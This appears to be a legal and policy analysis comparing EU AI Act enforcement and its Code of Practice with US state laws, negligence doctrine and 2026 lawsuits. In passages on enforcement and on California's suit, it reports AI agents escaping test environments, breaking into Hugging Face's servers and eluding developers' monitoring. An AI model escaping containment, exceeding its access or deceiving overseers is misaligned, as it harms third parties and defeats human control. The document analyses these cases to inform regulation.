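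The company in the example would have to present its evidence for the 75% and explain why removing 70% is enough. Its safety margin is five percentage points, which is small if the estimate comes from a few weeks of testing. The company might list a black market in vetted accounts among the conditions that would undermine its reasoning. If such a market then appeared, it would be difficult for the company to claim that nothing important had changed.

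The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory acting in good faith can delay the full report by up to 15 business days, but it must promptly send an interim report that includes the justification. The Office does not approve models before release, so customers may already be using the model when an official reads the company's argument for 70% and the Office has to decide whether to intervene.

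### The powers of the AI Office

The AI Act gives the enforcement powers to the Commission, which exercises them through the AI Office.

| Article | Power | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The material is necessary to assess compliance, or the scientific panel needs it for its work |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to it and even to source code | The information received is insufficient to assess compliance, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
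| 93(1)(b) | Request mitigations | An evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk |
| 93(1)(c) | Request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider, intentionally or negligently, broke the rules or failed to comply with a request |

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the first three of these articles as an escalating sequence. In the example, the Office would first ask for the company's vetting data. If the data did not settle the matter, the Office could test the system itself, or appoint independent experts to try to obtain a vetted account with false credentials. Before each step, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company.

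The conditions in Article 93 are uneven. The Office must evaluate a model before requesting mitigations under point (b), but point (c), which covers the much harsher step of taking the model off the market, mentions no evaluation. A court would probably expect one anyway, because proportionality requires good grounds for a recall. Point (a) allows the Commission to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties of model providers. As adopted in 2024, it does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to mitigate systemic risk. If a provider neglects that duty, the Office must therefore either evaluate the model before requesting a particular safeguard or seek a fine for the breach.

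A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. Christoph notes that this ceiling is lower than under the GDPR (4%) or the Digital Services Act (6%), the EU's law on online platforms. But the Commission imposes these fines itself, which avoids the uneven enforcement across 27 countries that has slowed the GDPR.

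Many disputes may end before the Commission imposes a fine. If a provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. The company in the example might offer stricter vetting and agree to withhold its model's most dangerous functions. The company and the Commission would then have negotiated the acceptable level of risk, and a court might never rule on whether 70% was enough.

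### Whose judgement of acceptable risk prevails

No provision specifies whether the Office may replace a provider's judgement of acceptable risk with its own. The best reading is that the Office cannot rewrite a signatory's criteria but can override the result of applying them to a particular model.

The Code lets signatories write their own acceptance criteria. The Office therefore cannot reject the 70% simply because it would have chosen 90%, but it can reject a poor justification. If the company never estimated how much harm the remaining 30% could do, it has not shown that its criteria keep the risk acceptable. It would then breach Measure 4.1 and could no longer cite the Code as good evidence that it complies with the Act.

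Article 93 gives the Office a more direct route, because the Office can request mitigations when it has a serious concern about systemic risk, whether or not the model meets the provider's own criteria. If the Office's evaluation showed that criminals could still use the model to shut down hospitals, the Office could request stronger safeguards even though the company had met its own 70% target. But it would have to substantiate its concern with evidence about that model, which is much more work than announcing a limit for everyone.

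A company could object that the Commission and the member states' Board accepted the Code as adequate, knowing that it left the criteria to signatories. The company could reasonably expect them to respect criteria it had chosen carefully. This argument is stronger against a fine than against a request for mitigations, because only a fine requires the company to be at fault, through intent or negligence. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code of practice into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

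### The scientific panel, standards bodies and the next Code

The scientific panel gives the Office expertise from outside the Commission and the companies. According to the European Commission, it has 60 members, most of them academics, who serve renewable two-year terms. They include Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who helped draft the Code's safety chapter.

The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. A third of the members, or 20 people, can authorise a request for information. The Office does not have to act on an alert. An alert would mainly serve as evidence in the dispute over vetting, since a company would find it harder to dismiss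 the Office's concern if most of the panel shared it.

Standards bodies could shift power towards companies, because a harmonised standard, unlike the Code, gives a provider a presumption of conformity. A standard that specified how to test account vetting could settle the argument over the 75%. If the standard also stated how much risk safeguards must remove, the Office would have to explain why meeting it was not enough. Company experts sit on the committees that write such standards, so industry would keep much of its influence. The courts would still make the final ruling on what a standard means, because the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

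The Code can also change. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate its review, particularly as standards emerge. The Code's chairs suggested a revision every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027. A revised Code could replace the criteria that signatories write for themselves with a common limit, but signatories that considered the limit too strict might leave.

### Review by the courts

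A company that objects to a binding decision can ask the EU's General Court to annul it, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The company has to comply with the decision while the case continues, unless the judges grant interim relief. The case may last longer than the model would have stayed on sale.

On complex technical questions, EU judges usually leave the Commission some discretion. They check whether it followed the right procedure, got its facts right and avoided any manifest error, rather than deciding the question afresh. The leading case on procedure, *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90, 1991), concerned an electron microscope that the university had imported from Japan. The university wanted an exemption from customs duty, which was available only if no European manufacturer made an equivalent instrument. The Commission consulted a group of experts,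 concluded that an equivalent existed and refused the exemption.

The Court of Justice declared the decision invalid without deciding which microscope was better. It held that an authority with discretion over technical matters must be especially careful about procedure. The authority has to examine all the relevant aspects carefully and impartially, hear the person affected and give adequate reasons. The Commission had not given the university a hearing or adequate reasons, and nothing showed that its experts knew the scientific fields in which the university would use the microscope.

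If the AI Office relied on a group of biologists to judge the vetting of cybersecurity accounts, its decision could fail on the same ground. The scientific panel's size and range of expertise reduce that risk, provided the Office consults members who know the relevant field.

Two later cases deal with uncertain predictions. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (T-13/99, 2002), a drug company challenged an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. The EU had acted because bacteria might become resistant and infect people. The court upheld the ban even though the EU's own scientific committee had not found an immediate danger. It let the public institutions choose an acceptable level of risk, and depart from their experts' advice if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. But they could not act on a purely hypothetical risk or insist on zero risk.

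*Commission v Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005) concerned a merger that the Commission had blocked because of how it expected the merged company to behave. The General Court annulled the decision, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment. Judges must check that the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough, and that it supports the conclusion. A prediction that depends on a long chain of causes and effects needs particularly convincing evidence.

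*Pfizer* supports the AI Office's position in the dispute over the 70%, because judges leave choices such as the tolerable level of risk to public authorities. The parallel is imperfect, since the institutions in that case were making public health rules, whereas the AI Office would be intervening against one company under a code that lets the company write its own criteria. *Tetra Laval* supports the company's position in the dispute over the 75%. If the Office claimed that vetting removed only 50% of the risk, a court would want to see how it had calculated that figure.

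Courts have more power over fines because Article 101 gives them unlimited jurisdiction. They can cancel, reduce or increase a fine instead of only checking the Commission's reasoning.

Judicial review mostly protects companies from an Office that is too strict, and there may be nobody who can challenge the Office in court for being too lenient. If the Office accepted the 70% and took no action, a hospital that feared an attack would struggle to bring a case, because the EU courts normally require an outsider to show that a decision concerns it directly and individually.

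### Enforcement so far

Mätzler dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Some accounts give a later date, perhaps because they rely on reports such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), published on 1 September.

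Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

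The title of the requests, "Simple request for information", probably comes from competition law. Under that law, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a simple request, but must issue a formal decision before it can fine the company for not answering. Euractiv describes a similar process under the AI Act, in which a second request comes before any fine for not answering.

The Commission's tone hardened after the summer's incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for the providers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and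 sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) covered the Commission's demand for answers on 12 October.

The scientific panel contributed to the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked the companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security practices. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

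On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not yet had to defend its own view of acceptable risk against a provider's.

The outcome may instead depend on whether the Act covers the incidents at all. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of the law's limits. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this puts the incidents outside the Office's authority.

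One good reply is that the duty in Article 55(1)(b) expressly includes systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and it would mean little if everything before release were outside the law. Another is that the exclusion ends once a model is on the market. OpenAI's escaped models included its flagship, Sol, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If Sol was already on sale in Europe when the test took place, the test was not "prior to" release. A company could answer that the version under test was a separate, unreleased model.

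Even if the lawyers are right about the escapes, the Office can ask whether the companies considered the escapes when they assessed the models they do sell. This seems to be the purpose of its questions about changes in risk assessment. The people who spoke to Bloomberg went further and suggested that the incidents themselves could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

### The Office's capacity

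Stan reports that the unit responsible for using the new powers had 36 people in July 2026. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure of 40 working on AI safety, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times estimate of about 40. The Code's chairs expected 5 to 15 providers, so 36 people would be about two to seven per provider, far fewer than each company has working on its models.

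Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a nonprofit, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the present number, and 2030 is a long way off at the current pace of AI development.

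The Office can draw on the scientific panel and on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and has paid outside organisations to develop tests. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, according to Mätzler. An employee who knew that the 75% figure was too optimistic could save the Office months of testing by reporting it.

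Experience with online platforms suggests that cases will be slow even with more staff. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. Christoph observes that platforms changed their behaviour once the Commission began asking questions and publishing preliminary findings, so a case can have some effect before it ends. But a frontier model may be obsolete within a year, so a correction that takes two years will mostly affect later models.

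### How much companies should decide

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act leaves private companies to decide which systemic risks exist and how far they extend. In Carey's view, legislators used the term "systemic risk" as a stand-in for their own uncertainty about general-purpose models, so the law gives the appearance of action without settling what anyone must prevent.

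Carey's criticism describes the first stage of the vetting dispute well, because the company chose the 70% and the Office has to argue against a figure already in place. It applies less to Article 93, where the test is the Commission's own concern. Carey also wrote a year before the Commission could use these powers. If the Office never evaluates a model or requests a mitigation, the Act will in practice work as Carey describes.

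The argument for this arrangement is that only developers know enough to make such decisions. They can test a model before anyone else sees it, they hold the records of attempted misuse, and they can change a safeguard within days. A limit that officials wrote in 2025 might refer to benchmarks on which the best models now get perfect scores. On this view, the Office learns what companies have decided from the reports they must file, and corrects bad decisions through enforcement.

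That is a good reason to let the company produce the first estimate of what vetting achieves, but a much weaker reason to let it choose the 70%. Knowing how a model works gives nobody special authority to decide how much danger a hospital's patients should face, and the company earns money from a lenient answer. The correction also depends on the Office being able to check what it reads. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as evaluation results and the use of computing power.

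Martino Lena's proposed taxonomy addresses the choice of the 70%. The AI Office would keep a public list of the points in a model's life where a developer has to make a value judgement, and each provider would add its decisions and the principles behind them. For example, in capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks. This is a cautious choice, but a reader could easily mistake it for a purely technical one.

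In the vetting dispute, the taxonomy would list the company's 70% alongside its competitors' figures. If three of them required 90%, the company would have to explain why people its customers might harm should get less protection. The entries would also help the Office write a decision that could withstand a court challenge, by showing that it had considered the alternatives. But they would not establish that 90% was right, and companies might all settle on the lowest figure that any of them had used without being penalised.

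Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Such a team could watch the company attack its own vetting system before release, and would know whether the 75% came from a fair test or from the best of several attempts. That would be better than reading a Model Report after the model is on sale, but it would add little to the argument over the 70%.

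Requiring companies to accept embedded evaluators would probably need new legislation, because Article 92 provides for access to the model by technical means and does not mention stationing officials at a company. Voluntary arrangements may come sooner. The AI Office has organised the *European AI Office workshop on embedded evaluations of GPAI models*, according to the European Commission, and Anthropic has committed to third-party embedded evaluators, according to Martino Lena. But a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation, and is most likely to want to when a dispute begins.

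People who work inside a company for years may also come to share its views. For this reason, the American nuclear regulator limits how long the inspectors it stations at power plants may stay at one site. Rotating staff takes more people, and the AI Office has few to spare. Teams of three at ten companies would occupy 30 of the 36 people in the unit, leaving six to read the Model Reports, run the evaluations and defend the Office's decisions in court.

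## Comparable duties in American law

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier AI. Developers in the United States are subject mainly to a few state statutes and to older, general liability rules developed by courts. The statutes require a company to publish its own safety rules and follow them. Liability law requires reasonable care, and a judge or jury usually decides what that meant after harm has occurred.

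### California's SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or similar harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for a new approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In September 2025 he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the country. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and does not include SB 1047's bar on unreasonable risk.

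California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

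This is narrower than the Code's list of four risks. It leaves out large-scale manipulation. It probably also leaves out an attack on a hospital in which a criminal directs a model step by step, because a human is overseeing the model.

SB 53 is clearer than the Code about marginal risk. A developer may disregard the danger from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if that information is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's model gives the same one.

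Each large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using its models internally. One of the ten is how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law does not require companies to adopt any particular standard, and it does not use the phrase "state of the art".

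A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. If a framework promises that outside experts will test every new model before release and the company skips the test for one model, the Attorney General does not have to prove that this made anyone less safe. If the framework had said that the company "may consider" outside tests, skipping one would not be a breach. Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones, and OpenAI's promise to keep risk within "acceptable levels" would be very hard to enforce.

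A company can also weaken its framework. It then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the public may learn of the change after it has taken effect.

SB 53 sets a minimum for openness but leaves the level of safety to each company. The best argument that it also sets a minimum level of safety is its definition of a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which a document with no mitigations would not meet. But the law does not specify how well the mitigations must work or how much risk may remain. The legislature's findings mention "due care" that is "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which is the closest American parallel to the EU's proportionality. However, the findings only describe what collective safety will depend on and, like an EU recital, create no duty.

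The law's defenders can reply that its transparency rules constrain companies. SB 53 prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The company may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. By contrast, companies normally submit the EU's Model Report when they put a model on the market.

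Nobody outside the company routinely checks that it follows its framework. A July 2025 draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the legislature dropped that requirement. The penalty is also small. $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties, while the AI Act allows fines of up to 3%.

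### New York's RAISE Act

New York came closer to setting a minimum standard. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer also had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before release. A company that fully followed its own safety plan could still have broken this law, because a court would have judged the risk for itself. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

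Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the amendments replaced much of the text with California's. The amended law no longer includes the bar on unreasonable risk. The maximum penalty fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as the governor's office announced in December 2025.

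The amended law goes further than California's in some respects. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it and share enforcement with the Attorney General, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains. The department has broad power to make rules, so it could demand more detail than SB 53 does, but it is doubtful that it could reinstate the minimum level of safety that the legislature removed. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

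Hochul had a point about specificity, since the passed bill did not define "unreasonable". But American courts have spent well over a century deciding in negligence cases which risks are unreasonable. The bill's main innovation was that the state could have enforced that standard before anyone was hurt.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence law requires people and companies to take reasonable care not to harm others. Someone who sues must show that the defendant owed them this duty, failed to meet it, and harmed them as a result. SB 53 expressly leaves such duties in place, so a developer that fully follows its own framework can still lose a negligence case.

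The best-known account of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge with nobody on board broke loose in New York Harbor and sank, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept an attendant there. Judge Learned Hand compared three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). The precaution is due when:

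B < P × L

Suppose it would cost a developer $300,000 a year to have staff monitor its tests of AI agents around the clock. Without the staff, there is a 2% chance each year that agents will escape and do $50 million of damage, so the expected loss (P × L) is $1 million a year. If the staff would stop every escape, the formula requires the developer to pay for them. If they would stop only a quarter of escapes, the benefit falls to $250,000 and the formula no longer requires them. The British ALARP rule still would, because $300,000 is not grossly disproportionate to $250,000.

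Courts rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually tell juries to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the jury weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of precautions without calculating. This makes negligence easier to apply to AI, where nobody knows the probability of harm, but it also makes the outcome of a case harder to predict. Negligence law also leaves some losses uncovered. California courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, which may be all that a business suffers when a cyberattack interrupts its service.

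### *The T.J. Hooper* and industry custom

A company accused of carelessness often answers that it followed normal practice in its industry. Hand considered that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Other tugs had heard the weather forecast by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Only one tug company had fitted its whole fleet with radios, so the owner of the two tugs could argue that going without was normal.

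The owner lost. Hand accepted that common practice usually shows what is reasonable, but held that courts have the final say on what care requires, because an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

The Code reaches much the same result by placing the state of the art above best practice, so a weak practice does not count as state of the art just because every company follows it. SB 53 refers to "industry-consensus best practices" and so relies on the kind of evidence that Hand refused to treat as conclusive.

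The Hand formula and the Code's state-of-the-art standard treat cost and maturity differently. Radios were cheap, reliable and already on the market, which made the tug case easy under the Hand formula. Under the Code, a method can be state of the art even if it is expensive and has only just emerged from research. A court applying the Hand formula would probably not have blamed a developer for not using Anthropic's first weapons classifiers in early 2025, when they were costly to run and only one company had tested them. After Anthropic published a much cheaper version, the position of a developer with a similar model and no such filter would have been much closer to the tug owner's.

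### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. The case is the first major test of how American law treats a developer whose models cause harm on their own.

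In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office argues that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could find new vulnerabilities and behave unpredictably, yet tested them in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had got out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

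The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and testing its models, that it monitored the models poorly and that it did not follow its own internal policies. The first allegation is weaker than it sounds, because evaluators have good reason to test a model without its usual safeguards. The allegations about containment and monitoring are more serious, because a developer that removes a model's internal safeguards has more reason to secure the environment around it. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

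The cover of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the state's Civil Code. The first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says that OpenAI's safety assurances misled the public. The second lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the rights of a whole community. Courts decide whether an interference is unreasonable partly by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct, which resembles the balancing step in EU law.

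The cover does not cite SB 53, but that law could still matter, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice. If the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly ignored were part of its published framework, the state would also have a claim under SB 53. The law's duty to report "critical safety incidents" fits the break-in poorly, because most of the categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

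Nuisance law can apply to products as well as polluted land. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. Bonta will presumably use OpenAI's own warnings to show that it, too, knew of the danger. OpenAI could distinguish the cases because much of the danger Bonta describes would come from future experiments, whereas the lead paint was already on the walls.

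Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions.

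Pusateri's first point is close to the tug owner's defence, and *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that it will not be enough by itself. If better isolation and closer monitoring were available at a reasonable cost, it should not matter that other labs also lacked them. OpenAI's best answer would be that nobody yet knew how to contain agents this capable, so there was no equivalent of the radio. The state could respond, as Hand's formula suggests, that in that case OpenAI could have postponed the test.

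Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers testing before a model goes on sale, which is a difficulty for the AI Office. California's suit also avoids this difficulty, because neither nuisance nor unfair competition law depends on a release date. But the state has had its own trouble getting information. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He now says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

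A direct ruling on negligence may come from Florida instead. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the state's attorney general has sued OpenAI for negligence and strict liability, among other claims, over harm to ChatGPT users.

### The nonprofits' suit

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court for a far more drastic order, one that would stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Like California, they rely on the Unfair Competition Law. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*).

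Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and no realistic plan to prevent harm, so the only adequate safeguard is to stop. It relies largely on the companies' own statements, including the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is true, a negligence award could not compensate the victims, which is a good reason to act before the harm occurs.

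The argument closely resembles Measure 4.2 of the Code, under which a signatory may not proceed unless it has found the risks acceptable. But here a judge would decide whether the risks are acceptable for five companies at once, without a statute that defines acceptable risk.

Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this condition by diverting resources to counter the practice it is challenging, which may help the nonprofits. They would still have to persuade a judge to halt an industry over harms that have mostly not happened. A narrower order about how companies contain their tests seems much more likely.

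### The federal bills

Congress could override much of this state law. President Trump cannot repeal state statutes by executive order, but in December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require licensed outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. It would also override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

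Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The developer could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result.

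The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

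Anthropic's draft reverses the EU's order, in which the Commission can make a binding decision first and the company has to comply while it appeals. Under the draft, the model stays available until the government wins. That protects a company from a careless or politically motivated official, but "imminent" is a demanding standard for a danger that may be certain only once an attack has begun.

Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research. His main complaints are that it sets no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators and would not let Commerce write any later. Its wording would also stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which could defeat suits like the nonprofits'. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise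 its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Until Congress acts, the European and American answers compare as follows.

| | AI Act and the Code | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Mitigate systemic risks; signatories must use appropriate measures and keep risks acceptable | The developer's own published framework | Reasonable care |
| Who sets it | Legislators and the Code's drafters in general terms; each signatory writes its own acceptance criteria | Each developer | Courts, case by case |
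| Who checks | The AI Office, then the EU courts | The state's Attorney General and, in New York, the Department of Financial Services | A judge or jury, if someone sues |
| When | From a model's release and throughout its life, with earlier testing in dispute | When the state suspects a breach, including before release | After harm |
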